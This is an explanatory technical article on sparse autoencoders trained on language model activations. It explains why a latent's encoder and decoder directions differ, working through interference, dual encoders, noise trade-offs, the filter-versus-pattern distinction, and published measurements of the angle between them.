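# Encoder and Decoder Directions in Sparse Autoencoders: Why They Differ and What That Means for Reading a Latent

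## What are the encoder and decoder directions of a latent?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those activations into parts that a person can interpret. It has one hidden layer, much wider than its input, and training pushes all but a few of the hidden units to zero on any given input. Each hidden unit, or latent, has two vectors. The encoder direction determines when the latent switches on, and the decoder direction is what the latent adds to the reconstruction while it is on. Some early SAEs for language models forced the two directions to be the same, but many later ones learn them separately, and they often end up at a wide angle to each other. This affects how to interpret a latent, because some of the usual methods depend on the encoder direction and others on the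 decoder direction.

### Features, directions and interference

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token at every layer. This vector, called the activation, is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer reads from and adds to a shared running vector called the residual stream. Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream.

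Work on SAEs generally assumes that a feature, a property the model represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes an activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. For example, the activation of a token from a French sentence in a legal contract contains some amount of a "French" direction and some of a "legal" direction, plus much else.

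A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but a model can benefit from representing more features than that. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks do so when the features are sparse (rarely present), by giving them overlapping directions. They call this superposition. The overlap causes little interference in high dimensions, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out that language models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most. They found strong superposition in all four families of open models they analyzed.

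Storing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and only two dimensions to hold them. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network arranged the five directions as a pentagon. Suppose the pentagon is regular, its directions have length 1, and only feature A is active, at strength 1. Projecting the activation onto A's direction correctly gives 1, but projecting it onto either neighbour's direction gives 0.31, even though that feature is absent. The other two features score −0.81. Negative scores are easy to discard, but the false 0.31 also has to be filtered out, which is harder.

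If two features that are not neighbours, A and C, are both active at strength 1, their sum has length 0.62 and points in the same direction as B, the feature between them. The activation is therefore the same as if B alone were active at strength 0.62. Only the assumption that few features are active at once favours the interpretation with B alone, which is why sparsity is central to any attempt to undo superposition.

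### The equations

An SAE makes that attempt with two simple steps. For an activation x it computes

z = σ(Wᵀx + b)

x̂ = Dz + b_dec

Here z is the code, a vector with one number per latent, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Column i of the matrix W is the encoder direction wᵢ of latent i, and column i of D, the dictionary, is its decoder direction dᵢ. For a single latent, the first line becomes zᵢ = σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), which projects the activation onto wᵢ, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function σ. In the second line, x̂ is a fixed offset plus the sum of all the decoder directions, each multiplied by its zᵢ. There are far more latents than dimensions in x. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic mostly studied an SAE with 4,096 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues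 (2024) trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets the exchange rate between them.

Three choices of σ are common. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and designers pair it with an L1 penalty, the sum of all the latent activations. TopK, which goes back at least to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and otherwise outputs zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained it with an L0 penalty, which counts the active latents. Google's interpretability team used JumpReLU again for the SAEs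 in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which cover every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

The choice of activation function matters in the pentagon, where the true feature scores 1 and each neighbour scores 0.31. A ReLU latent can remove the false score only through its bias, and a bias of −0.31 also lowers the true score to 0.69. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.4 outputs 0 for the false score and 1 for the true one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues justify their design by arguing that ReLU forces a compromise between false positives and underestimated strengths.

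### What one latent reads and writes

Consider a ReLU latent in two dimensions with w = (−0.2, 1.4), b = −0.2 and d = (0.6, 0.8). Let the activation be x = (2, 1.5).

The latent takes the inner product w·x = −0.4 + 2.1 = 1.7. Adding the bias gives 1.5, which is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and z = 1.5. The latent then contributes 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2) to the reconstruction. Other latents and the offset b_dec must supply the remaining (1.1, 0.3).

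For a different activation, x = (2, 0.3), the inner product with the encoder direction is 0.02, and the bias brings the score below zero, so the latent stays off. But the inner product with the decoder direction d is 1.44, so someone who looked only at d would expect the latent to fire.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder direction as reading from the residual stream and the decoder direction as writing into it. However, an SAE normally runs beside the model, so a latent writes only into the reconstruction x̂. The model's computation changes only if a researcher replaces x with x̂, or adds or subtracts a decoder direction. Liu and Deng also note that earlier work usually identified a latent with its decoder direction alone, whereas they treat it as the pair of directions.

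### Tied and untied weights

An SAE has tied weights if each latent's encoder direction is set equal to its decoder direction (W = D), and untied weights if training adjusts the two separately.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tied the encoder and decoder weights because they expected the directions that detect and define a feature to be the same or very similar, and because tying halves the memory use and removes any doubt about which direction to interpret. They saw no loss of performance on the residual stream but some loss on the activations of MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention in a transformer. Bricken and colleagues, who worked on an MLP layer, left the weights untied and reported that the trained encoder directions of similar latents tilt away from one another, which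 reduces confusion between the latents.

Tied *initialization* makes the encoder and decoder directions match only at the start of training. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which helps prevent latents that never fire, and then let the two diverge. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes each latent at initialization as an approximately self-consistent "detector" and "writer". Whether it stays that way depends on the training.

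### Two measures of agreement

The encoder-decoder cosine, w·d / (‖w‖‖d‖), measures how closely the two directions align. It is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. In an SAE with tied weights it is always 1. For the latent above, w·d = 1, ‖w‖ = √2 and ‖d‖ = 1, so the cosine is about 0.71 and the angle is 45 degrees.

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) call the inner product w·d, not divided by the vectors' lengths, the alignment score. Adding d to the activation raises the latent's score before the nonlinearity by w·d, so an alignment score of 1 means that the latent reads back exactly the amount it writes. They illustrate why 1 is the natural value with the smallest possible SAE, a single latent without biases that has to reconstruct a single activation x. Perfect reconstruction requires x = ReLU(w·x)d,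 so x must be a positive multiple of d, and substituting that multiple for x gives w·d = 1.

A latent can have an alignment score of 1 even if its encoder and decoder directions are not parallel. In the example latent, the angle between them is 45 degrees, but w·d = −0.12 + 1.12 = 1 because the encoder direction is longer than the decoder direction. If the decoder direction has length 1, the score can be 1 at any angle below 90 degrees, provided that w is long enough.

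The two measures also behave differently when the vectors change length. The table shows the example latent applied to x = (2, 1.5) before and after two changes of scale.

| | Original | w and b halved, d doubled | w and b doubled, d unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction w | (−0.2, 1.4) | (−0.1, 0.7) | (−0.4, 2.8) |
| Bias b | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Decoder direction d | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
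| Latent activation z | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Contribution to x̂ | (0.9, 1.2) | (0.9, 1.2) | (1.8, 2.4) |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Alignment score | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Scaling the encoder down and the decoder up by the same factor changes neither the reconstruction nor the alignment score, which is the inner product of the two directions. Scaling the encoder alone changes both. The cosine stays the same in either case, so it misses rescalings that change the reconstruction, which is why Brzozowski and Chung prefer the inner product. The cosine is still useful because it shows whether the latent reads and writes along the same line, but the two measures are not interchangeable.

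In the table's second column, the latent's activation is half as large but the reconstruction is unchanged. An SAE with a plain L1 penalty could therefore keep reducing its penalty indefinitely by making encoders smaller and decoders larger. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1, while other designers multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. The exact equivalence in the table holds for ReLU SAEs. In a JumpReLU SAE, the threshold has to shrink along with the encoder, and in a TopK SAE, rescaling one latent can change whether it ranks among the k largest.

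### What counts as a low cosine

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 is far larger than chance would produce, because two random directions there are almost always close to perpendicular. If we take two random unit vectors and rotate the space so that one lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/n. The cosine is therefore typically about 1/√n in size, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. In the 512-dimensional layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, 1/√n is about 0.044.

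A cosine of 0.5 is more than eleven times that, so chance cannot plausibly explain it. But the two directions are still 60 degrees apart, and only a quarter of the encoder direction's squared length lies along the decoder direction (0.5² = 0.25). The other three quarters lie in directions that the latent never writes to. In a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, the researcher Neel Nanda reported a median cosine of 0.5 for an SAE that he had trained on another one-layer model.

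### Two ways of interpreting a latent

The most common way to find out what a latent stands for is to collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and look for what they share. For large numbers of latents, a language model does this. Cunningham and colleagues prompted a model to describe a latent from sample texts, then prompted it again to predict the latent's activation on other texts from that description. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The ranking of texts depends on w·x + b and not on the decoder direction.

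The other way is to change the model's activation and watch the output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a typical steering recipe, which scales the decoder direction to length 1, multiplies it by a chosen coefficient and adds the result to the activation at every token. This recipe does not use the encoder. Ablation, which removes a latent's contribution, uses both vectors, since the encoder determines how much to subtract and the decoder determines the direction.

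The two methods often agree. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and the latent's decoder direction raised the probability of further Arabic characters. But the methods can also give different descriptions of one latent, even when its encoder and decoder vectors are identical. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fired almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s", as in "let's". Their weights were tied, so the same vector produced both results, and later layers used the information that the token was an apostrophe to predict the next token. In an untied SAE, the descriptions can also differ because the top-activating texts depend on w and the effect of steering depends on d.

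## Why does the best direction for detecting a feature differ from the one that represents it?

A decoder direction only has to match what its feature adds to the activation, but an encoder direction has to recover the strength of that feature from an activation that also contains other features. If the features overlap, a single vector cannot do both exactly.

Bricken and colleagues describe three latents that fire on different kinds of base64 strings (binary data written as ordinary characters). The latents' decoder directions are very similar, but their encoder directions tilt away from each other, which reduces cross-talk, the part of a latent's score that comes from other features. Neel Nanda generalized this in a comment on the paper, arguing that the encoder direction is the best direction to project onto for detecting a feature while minimizing interference from similar ones, and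 that the decoder direction approximates the feature's "true" direction regardless of interference. He took the median cosine of 0.5 he found between the two as evidence that they should not be tied. His explanation is an intuition, but a short derivation supports it and predicts how far apart the two directions should be.

### The dual encoder

Suppose that we already know which latents should be active on an input and are missing only their strengths. Let S be this set of latents, D_S the matrix of their decoder directions and z_S their strengths. The best strengths minimize the squared error ‖x − D_S z_S‖². At the minimum, the remaining error must be perpendicular to every active decoder direction, because otherwise a small change to one of the strengths would reduce it further. In symbols,

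D_Sᵀ(x − D_S z_S) = 0

and solving for the strengths gives

z_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹ D_Sᵀ x

This is a linear function of x, so an encoder can compute it exactly for this support, using the encoder directions

W_S = D_S (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, treat this matrix as the ideal encoder for a given support, or set of active latents. Its columns are the dual encoder. It satisfies W_SᵀD_S = I, so each encoder direction has a dot product of 1 with its own decoder direction and 0 with every other active one. This holds as long as no active decoder direction is a linear combination of the others and all the strengths are positive.

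The entries of D_SᵀD_S are the inner products between pairs of active decoder directions. If the directions have length 1, the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are the overlaps between different directions. A tied encoder computes D_Sᵀx, which equals D_SᵀD_S z_S when x = D_S z_S. Each feature's score therefore includes the strengths of the other active features, weighted by their overlap with it. The dual encoder removes this mixing by applying the inverse of D_SᵀD_S. W_S equals D_S only if D_SᵀD_S is the identity, which means the active decoder directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other.

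Two features in two dimensions show the effect. Let d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6. The formula gives the dual encoder directions w₁ = (1, −0.75) and w₂ = (0, 1.25). The table compares the scores before any bias or threshold is applied.

| Features present | Activation x | Tied scores (latent 1, latent 2) | Dual scores (latent 1, latent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
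| Feature 1 at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0.6 | 1, 0 |
| Feature 2 at strength 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 2 | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2, 2.6 | 1, 2 |

When only feature 2 is present, the tied encoder gives latent 1 a score of 0.6. When both features are present, it overestimates both strengths, and the reconstruction from its scores is (3.76, 2.08) instead of (2.2, 1.6). The dual scores are correct in every row.

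A threshold or a negative bias could remove the false 0.6, but this doesn't work in general. If feature 2 is present at strength 3, the tied score of latent 1 is 1.8, which is higher than its score when feature 1 itself is present at strength 1, so no threshold can reject the first case and keep the second. The dual score is 0 however strong feature 2 becomes. A bias has a similar limit because it is the same for every input. Costa and Tolooshams show that a bias can compensate for the average cross-talk on the inputs where a latent is active, but generally not for how the cross-talk varies between inputs.

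### How far the encoder has to tilt

The dual direction w₁ is perpendicular to d₂. To get it, we take d₁, subtract the part that lies along d₂, and lengthen what remains until it scores 1 on d₁. For any two decoder directions of length 1 with overlap ρ, this gives

w₁ = (d₁ − ρd₂) / (1 − ρ²)

and the cosine between w₁ and d₁ is √(1 − ρ²). In the example the cosine is 0.8, and the encoder direction tilts 37 degrees away from the decoder direction. The alignment score is still 1.

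With more than two active latents, the same reasoning applies to the part of d₁ that the other active decoder directions can jointly reproduce. If that part accounts for a fraction R² of d₁'s squared length, the cosine is √(1 − R²). Nanda's median cosine of 0.5 would correspond to an R² of 0.75. A single neighbour would need an overlap of 0.87 to produce this, making it nearly a duplicate of the latent, but nineteen neighbours with an overlap of only 0.2 each would be enough if they were perpendicular to one another. SAEs often have that many latents active at once, and Costa and Tolooshams trained theirs with about 40.

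Even if two decoder directions overlap heavily, they affect each other's duals only if their latents are sometimes active on the same input. Each support (the set of latents active on an input) therefore has its own dual, and a fixed encoder can only be a compromise between them. Costa and Tolooshams nevertheless found that trained untied encoders keep cross-talk near zero for pairs of latents that are often active together.

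### The price in noise

The dual encoder removes cross-talk, but its vector is longer, and a longer vector picks up more noise. Suppose the activation also contains random noise with variance σ² in every direction. The noise in the score is the inner product of w with the noise vector, and its variance is σ²‖w‖². This is σ² for the tied encoder direction (1, 0) and about 1.56σ² for the dual direction (1, −0.75), which has length 1.25.

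In general, the noise variance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of a tied encoder, where ρ is the overlap. An overlap of 0.3 raises the variance by about 10%, and an overlap of 0.9 multiplies it by more than five. The factor equals 1 divided by the squared cosine between the encoder and decoder directions, so at a cosine of 0.5 the variance is four times as large. Noise here means everything in the activation that the active latents do not account for, including weak features that have no latent of their own.

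Whether the tilt is worth its price depends on how often and how strongly the other feature appears. The tied score's squared error is on average ρ²·E[z₂²] + σ², where E[z₂²] is the mean squared strength of feature 2 over the inputs in question. The dual score's is σ²/(1 − ρ²). Comparing the two shows that the dual encoder wins when

E[z₂²] > σ²/(1 − ρ²)

With an overlap of 0.6, tilting the encoder away from a neighbouring feature that is always present at strength 1 reduces the average error only if the noise has a standard deviation below 0.8. If the same feature is present on only 1% of the inputs, its mean squared strength falls to 0.01, and the tilt helps only if the noise's standard deviation is below 0.08. An encoder that minimizes the average error should therefore tilt away from common neighbours and ignore rare ones. In intermediate cases, the best direction lies between the tied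 and the dual one.

### What the statistics of the data add

To find that direction, we need to know how features vary together as well as how they overlap. Suppose that we have a large sample of activations x and already know the strengths z of the features in each. Measure both from their means, since the biases of the SAE can absorb those. Predicting the strengths from the activations is then an ordinary linear regression, and its solution is

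W = Σₓ⁻¹ Cov(x, z)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Reconstructing the activations from the strengths is the reverse regression, with the solution

D = E[xzᵀ] E[zzᵀ]⁻¹

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, derive both formulas for brain recordings. Both formulas contain the covariance between activations and feature strengths, since E[xzᵀ] equals Cov(x, z) once the means are subtracted. The encoder formula multiplies this covariance by a matrix that corrects for correlations among the coordinates of the activation, while the matrix in the decoder formula corrects for correlations among the features.

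Correlated features therefore affect the two vectors differently. The table uses d₁ and d₂ from the example and shows the formulas' results for feature 1 at three levels of correlation between the two strengths. Both strengths have a variance of 1, and each coordinate has added noise with a variance of 0.25.

| Correlation of strengths | Best encoder direction | Best decoder direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
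| −0.5 | (0.73, −0.52) | (1, 0) | 0.82 |
| 0 | (0.74, −0.40) | (1, 0) | 0.88 |
| +0.5 | (0.68, −0.22) | (1, 0) | 0.95 |

The decoder direction is d₁ in every row. The encoder direction changes with the correlation because feature 2 can be evidence about feature 1. If the two tend to occur together, evidence for feature 2 is weak evidence for feature 1, and cancelling it completely would discard information. If they tend to exclude each other, the encoder should tilt further. In the uncorrelated case, the mean squared error of the best encoder is 0.26, against 0.39 for the dual and 0.61 for the tied encoder. Without noise, the best encoder direction would equal the dual at all three correlations.

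The decoder direction stays fixed only because the regression includes both features. If the SAE has no latent for feature 2, the best decoder direction for feature 1 at a correlation of +0.5 becomes (1.3, 0.4), because the decoder also has to reconstruct the part of feature 2 that correlates with feature 1. The best encoder direction is still (0.68, −0.22). The decoder now tilts toward d₂ while the encoder tilts away from it, so the cosine between them falls from 0.95 to 0.82.

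These formulas are for linear regression, and an SAE is not linear. Its encoder has to be accurate mainly on inputs where the latent fires, because the activation function outputs zero on the rest. The encoder also has to infer the feature strengths, which the formulas treat as known. The regressions still show which way each vector should move, but they do not predict exact angles for a trained SAE.

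### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem well before SAEs. Haufe and colleagues were concerned with researchers who train a linear classifier on brain recordings and then assume that the channels (electrodes or small volumes of brain tissue) with large weights are where the process they are studying occurs. In one of their examples, a surgeon who used these weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. They call the weights that extract a signal a *filter*, and how the signal appears across the channels a *pattern*. An encoder direction is a filter and a decoder direction is a pattern.

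Their simplest example has two channels. Channel 1 records the signal plus a strong disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The signal appears only in channel 1, so its pattern is (1, 0). The filter's two weights are equally large, so someone who read them as a map of the signal would wrongly place it in both channels. This filter is the dual encoder for the pattern (1, 0) when the other active direction is the disturbance's, (1, 1), and the cosine between filter and pattern is 0.71.

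A classifier can even give more weight to an irrelevant channel than to a relevant one. In another example, two classes of recordings differ only in channel 1, but the background activity in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone. The improvement over channel 1 alone depends on the weight on channel 2, although channel 2 contains no information about the class by itself.

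Haufe and colleagues also proved that every linear filter has a unique matching pattern, provided that the leftover noise is uncorrelated with the extracted signals. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to Σₓw, the covariance between each channel and the filter's output. The two vectors are parallel if, for example, the channels are uncorrelated and vary equally, but Haufe and colleagues note that real recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated channels. They tested the conversion on five rhythmic components extracted from recordings of a resting person's electrical brain activity. Modeling each pattern as the effect of a single electrical source in the brain gave correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, while doing the same for the filters gave only 0.27 to 0.56. This is good evidence that the patterns describe something physical and the filters do not, at least for signals that spread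 through the head roughly linearly.

When there are as many filters as channels, the matching patterns are the columns of the inverse of Wᵀ. A linear autoencoder that encoded the two-feature example with d₁ and d₂ would therefore reconstruct best by decoding with the duals, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). In this linear case, even when the encoder uses the correct feature directions, tying the decoder to it gives the best reconstruction only if those directions are perpendicular. The nonlinear function in an SAE changes this by removing many of the false scores before decoding, but those that remain still affect the best decoder.

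*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) finds the same split in language models without using SAEs. It compares directions for detecting a concept (probing) with directions for pushing the model toward it (steering). The comparison starts from Δμ, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Under the usual assumption that both classes have the same bell-shaped spread, the best linear detector is Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, where Σ_W is the covariance within each class. The detector's matching pattern is Δμ, up to scale. This is because the full covariance of the activations is Σ_W plus a multiple of ΔμΔμᵀ, and multiplying it by Σ_W⁻¹Δμ gives a multiple of Δμ.

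Sadeghi and Becker then built a continuous family of directions between a version of the detector and Δμ, and tested each on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured how well each direction separated held-out examples of truthfulness or sentiment, and how strongly it steered the model at a fixed amount of disruption to its predictions on neutral text. The best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger steering effect than Δμ, although this advantage shrank or vanished when they used matched texts for probing and steering. The pattern of a concept is therefore a better guide to steering than its best detector, but the algebra does not guarantee that it is the best steering direction, because the effect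 of steering also depends on how later layers respond.

Sparse coding, the older field from which SAEs descend, has a related distinction between a unit's basis function, the piece of an image it contributes to the reconstruction, and its receptive field, the stimulus to which it responds. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, proposed a sparse code as an account of cells in the visual cortex. When there are more basis functions than dimensions, the functions overlap, and a sparse code uses only those that a given image requires. No single linear receptive field can then describe a unit exactly, because its response also depends on which other units can help represent the same image.

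### Directions in which activations barely vary

The encoder tilts described so far each serve a purpose, but a tilt can also lower the cosine while barely changing the latent's score. Suppose a latent's encoder direction w and decoder direction d are the same unit vector, and we add to w a vector of length 1.73 in a direction u perpendicular to d. The cosine between w and d falls from 1 to 0.5. If the activations have a standard deviation of only 0.01 along u, the score typically changes by about 0.017. That is negligible for a feature whose strength is around 1. The latent switches on or off differently only for inputs whose scores were already within a few hundredths of its threshold.

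Training does little to correct such a component. Adding t·u to the encoder direction changes the reconstruction by t times the activation's (small) component along u, so it adds roughly t² times the variance along u to the squared error. Adding t·u to the decoder direction adds t² times the latent's mean squared strength. In the example, where the mean squared strength is 1, the added error is about 0.0003 for the encoder and 3 for the decoder. The reconstruction loss therefore determines the decoder direction in every dimension, but the encoder direction only in dimensions where the activations vary. How large the encoder's component along u becomes depends on its initial value and the details of the optimizer.

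The regression formula for the encoder has a similar weakness. It multiplies by Σₓ⁻¹, which amounts to dividing by the variance in each direction, so a small error in an estimated covariance can produce a large weight wherever the variance is tiny. Sadeghi and Becker had to add a constant to every variance because they had fewer examples than dimensions. Haufe and colleagues saw this instability in practice when recordings from the same person in the same session frequently produced considerably different filters, while the corresponding patterns remained relatively stable. They attribute this to the filters' dependence on the noise, which changes between recordings.

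Conversely, w and d can have a high cosine and still give very different scores. If w differs from d by a vector of length 0.1, the cosine is 0.995. But if the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along that vector, the score changes by about 1, as much as the feature contributes.

A more informative comparison weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. One option is to calculate the correlation between w·x and d·x over a sample of real activations. If the activations have a standard deviation of 1 along d, and their variation along u is independent of that along d, this correlation is above 0.999 in the example with a cosine of 0.5 and only 0.71 in the example with a cosine of 0.995. Another option is to compare d with the encoder direction's pattern, Σₓw, because multiplying by the covariance shrinks the components along which the activations barely vary. Nanda's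 median of 0.5 is a plain cosine, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from suppressing interference and how much has no effect on when the latents fire.

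## How far apart are the two directions in trained autoencoders?

In published measurements, the encoder and decoder directions of a typical latent are about 24 to 60 degrees apart (cosines of 0.91 to 0.5). Every SAE family in these studies shows a clear gap, but its size varies widely, and researchers have tested few of the possible reasons.

Neel Nanda's median cosine of 0.5 dates from 2023. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the cosine in SAEs trained on text embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole text for uses such as search. More recently, Liu and Deng compared layers of two large language models, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured angles across many families of SAEs on smaller models. Brzozowski and Chung measured the alignment score instead of the cosine.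 The 2023 and 2024 results in the table don't come from the residual stream, where most later SAEs operate.

| Study | Model and activations | SAE | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, 2023 (early) | One-layer model, 2,048 MLP neurons | Replication of Bricken and colleagues' SAE | Median cosine, without rarely firing latents | 0.5 (60°), with peaks near 0.5 and 0.75 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, 2024 (early) | OpenAI embeddings of machine-learning abstracts | TopK, 64 active of 9,216 latents | Mean cosine | 0.57 (55°) |
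| Liu and Deng, 2026 | Gemma-2-9B, residual stream | Gemma Scope, 16,384 latents | Mean cosine per layer | About 0.8 (37°), falling to about 0.55 (57°) in early layers |
| Liu and Deng, 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream | Llama Scope, 32,768 latents | Mean cosine per layer | Well below Gemma's at every depth |
| Zhang and Wang, 2026 | Models with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters | Several families, including ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU | Median angle per family | 24–50° (cosines of 0.91 to 0.64) |
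| Brzozowski and Chung, 2026 | Pythia 70M, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, one layer each | Three pretrained SAEs | Distribution of alignment scores | Two groups, near 0 and near 1 |

### Can interference explain a gap this large?

Like Nanda, O'Neill and colleagues attribute the gap to interference between similar latents. They compared each latent's encoder-decoder cosine with its highest decoder similarity to any other latent and found a slight negative correlation. The explanation predicts a negative correlation, so this is weak support for it. A strong correlation would be surprising even if the explanation were correct, because a latent and its nearest neighbour may rarely be active together.

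A harder test is to compare the measured mean cosine with a rough estimate that assumes the active latents have random decoder directions. On average, a fraction (k − 1)/n of the squared length of any one of these directions can then be reproduced by the others, where k is the number of active latents and n the number of dimensions. The SAE in the table had 64 active latents in 1,536 dimensions, so the fraction is 63/1,536, or about 0.04. With this fraction as R², the dual-encoder formula √(1 − R²) gives a cosine of about 0.98. The measured mean of 0.57 corresponds to a fraction of 0.68, more than sixteen times as large.

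Interference can therefore explain the whole gap only if latents that fire together have decoder directions much more similar than chance would produce. This is plausible, because related features tend to occur together. O'Neill and colleagues found families in which several narrow latents fire alongside one broad latent. But part of the gap may come from encoder components that barely affect the score, and the cosine alone is not enough to tell the two causes apart.

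Zhang and Wang propose a different cause. They found that activations cluster around a common mean direction in every model they examined. A latent whose encoder direction pointed along this mean would fire on nearly every input, so they argue that sparsity forces encoder directions to be almost perpendicular to it. They describe encoders as gates and decoder directions as specifying content, and they consider the mismatch natural and necessary.

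Their measurements do not support this as an explanation of the whole gap. The median angle to the mean was 88 to 93 degrees for encoder directions and 90 to 94 degrees for decoder directions, depending on the SAE family. These medians differ by at most six degrees, and typically by one or two, so most of a 24–50 degree gap must lie in other directions. In a residual stream with 768 dimensions, a random vector is typically within about two degrees of perpendicular to any fixed direction, so angles this close to 90 degrees can also arise by chance. Sparsity does not require a right angle either, because a component that is the same in every activation only adds a constant to the latent's score, which the encoder bias can subtract.

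The idea that the encoder acts as a gate has better support in individual cases. In a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found two latents with similar decoder directions (a cosine of 0.74) but very different encoder directions (0.21). One apparently fires after articles and the other after possessives. When they added the decoder directions to the model's activations after unfinished phrases such as "His ultimate", the score of the next word "aim" rose by 0.47 more than with control directions. The two latents write nearly the same thing, and their encoders determine when each one does so. However, fewer than 4% of the pairs with similar decoder directions met the criteria for this pattern, so it cannot explain the gap between encoder and decoder directions in typical latents.

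### Two groups of alignment scores

Brzozowski and Chung computed the alignment score, w·d, for the latents of three pretrained SAEs. In each SAE the scores formed two groups, many near 1 and a substantial fraction near 0. They report that this holds across all modern SAE architectures, but one SAE from each of three models is a small sample for that claim.

A working latent should have an alignment score fairly close to 1, whether or not its encoder tilts. With noise, the best score is somewhat lower than the dual encoder's 1. In the earlier example with correlated features, the best encoders score 0.68 to 0.74. A latent with a score near 0 does not detect what it writes, because adding its decoder direction to an activation barely changes whether it fires.

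Zhang and Wang regard the mismatch as necessary, while Brzozowski and Chung regard poor alignment as a defect of training. The two views are compatible because one pair measured angles and the other measured inner products.

Brzozowski and Chung conjecture that latents with alignment scores near or below 0 are uninterpretable artifacts, and they compared the score with two measures of quality. The first, rediscovery, is the highest cosine between a latent's direction and any direction in a larger SAE's dictionary. Its correlation with the alignment score was 0.65. Huben (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, had reported that rediscovery also has two peaks, near 0.3 and 1, and speculated that latents in the lower group are dead or reflect random noise. The second measure was an automated interpretability score, with the language model Gemma 3 27B as the judge, and its correlation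 with the alignment score was 0.32.

Given these correlations, a linear fit on the alignment score would explain about 42% of the variance in rediscovery and 10% in interpretability. Both correlations come from small ReLU SAEs on a Pythia model, not from the three SAEs whose scores fell into two groups, so the relationship may differ for larger models or other activation functions.

When two measures each have two peaks, the correlation between them can also come entirely from the difference between the groups. The correlation of 0.65 is good evidence that latents scoring near 0 are usually not rediscovered, but much weaker evidence that a latent scoring 0.9 is better than one scoring 0.7. Neither correlation involves the cosine, so a wide angle by itself is not evidence of a bad latent.

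### Latents that almost never fire

Controlling interference does not explain the mismatch in latents that rarely fire. In Nanda's replication, about 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. He did not find them interpretable, and removing them lowered his measure of reconstruction quality only from 92% to 91%.

The rare latents in Nanda's SAE had almost identical encoder directions, and 97.5% of them had a cosine above 0.95 with the group's average. When Nanda trained another SAE from a different random seed, its rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction as those in the first, with a cosine of 0.96 between the two averages. The decoder directions were scattered, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes them as indistinguishable from random.

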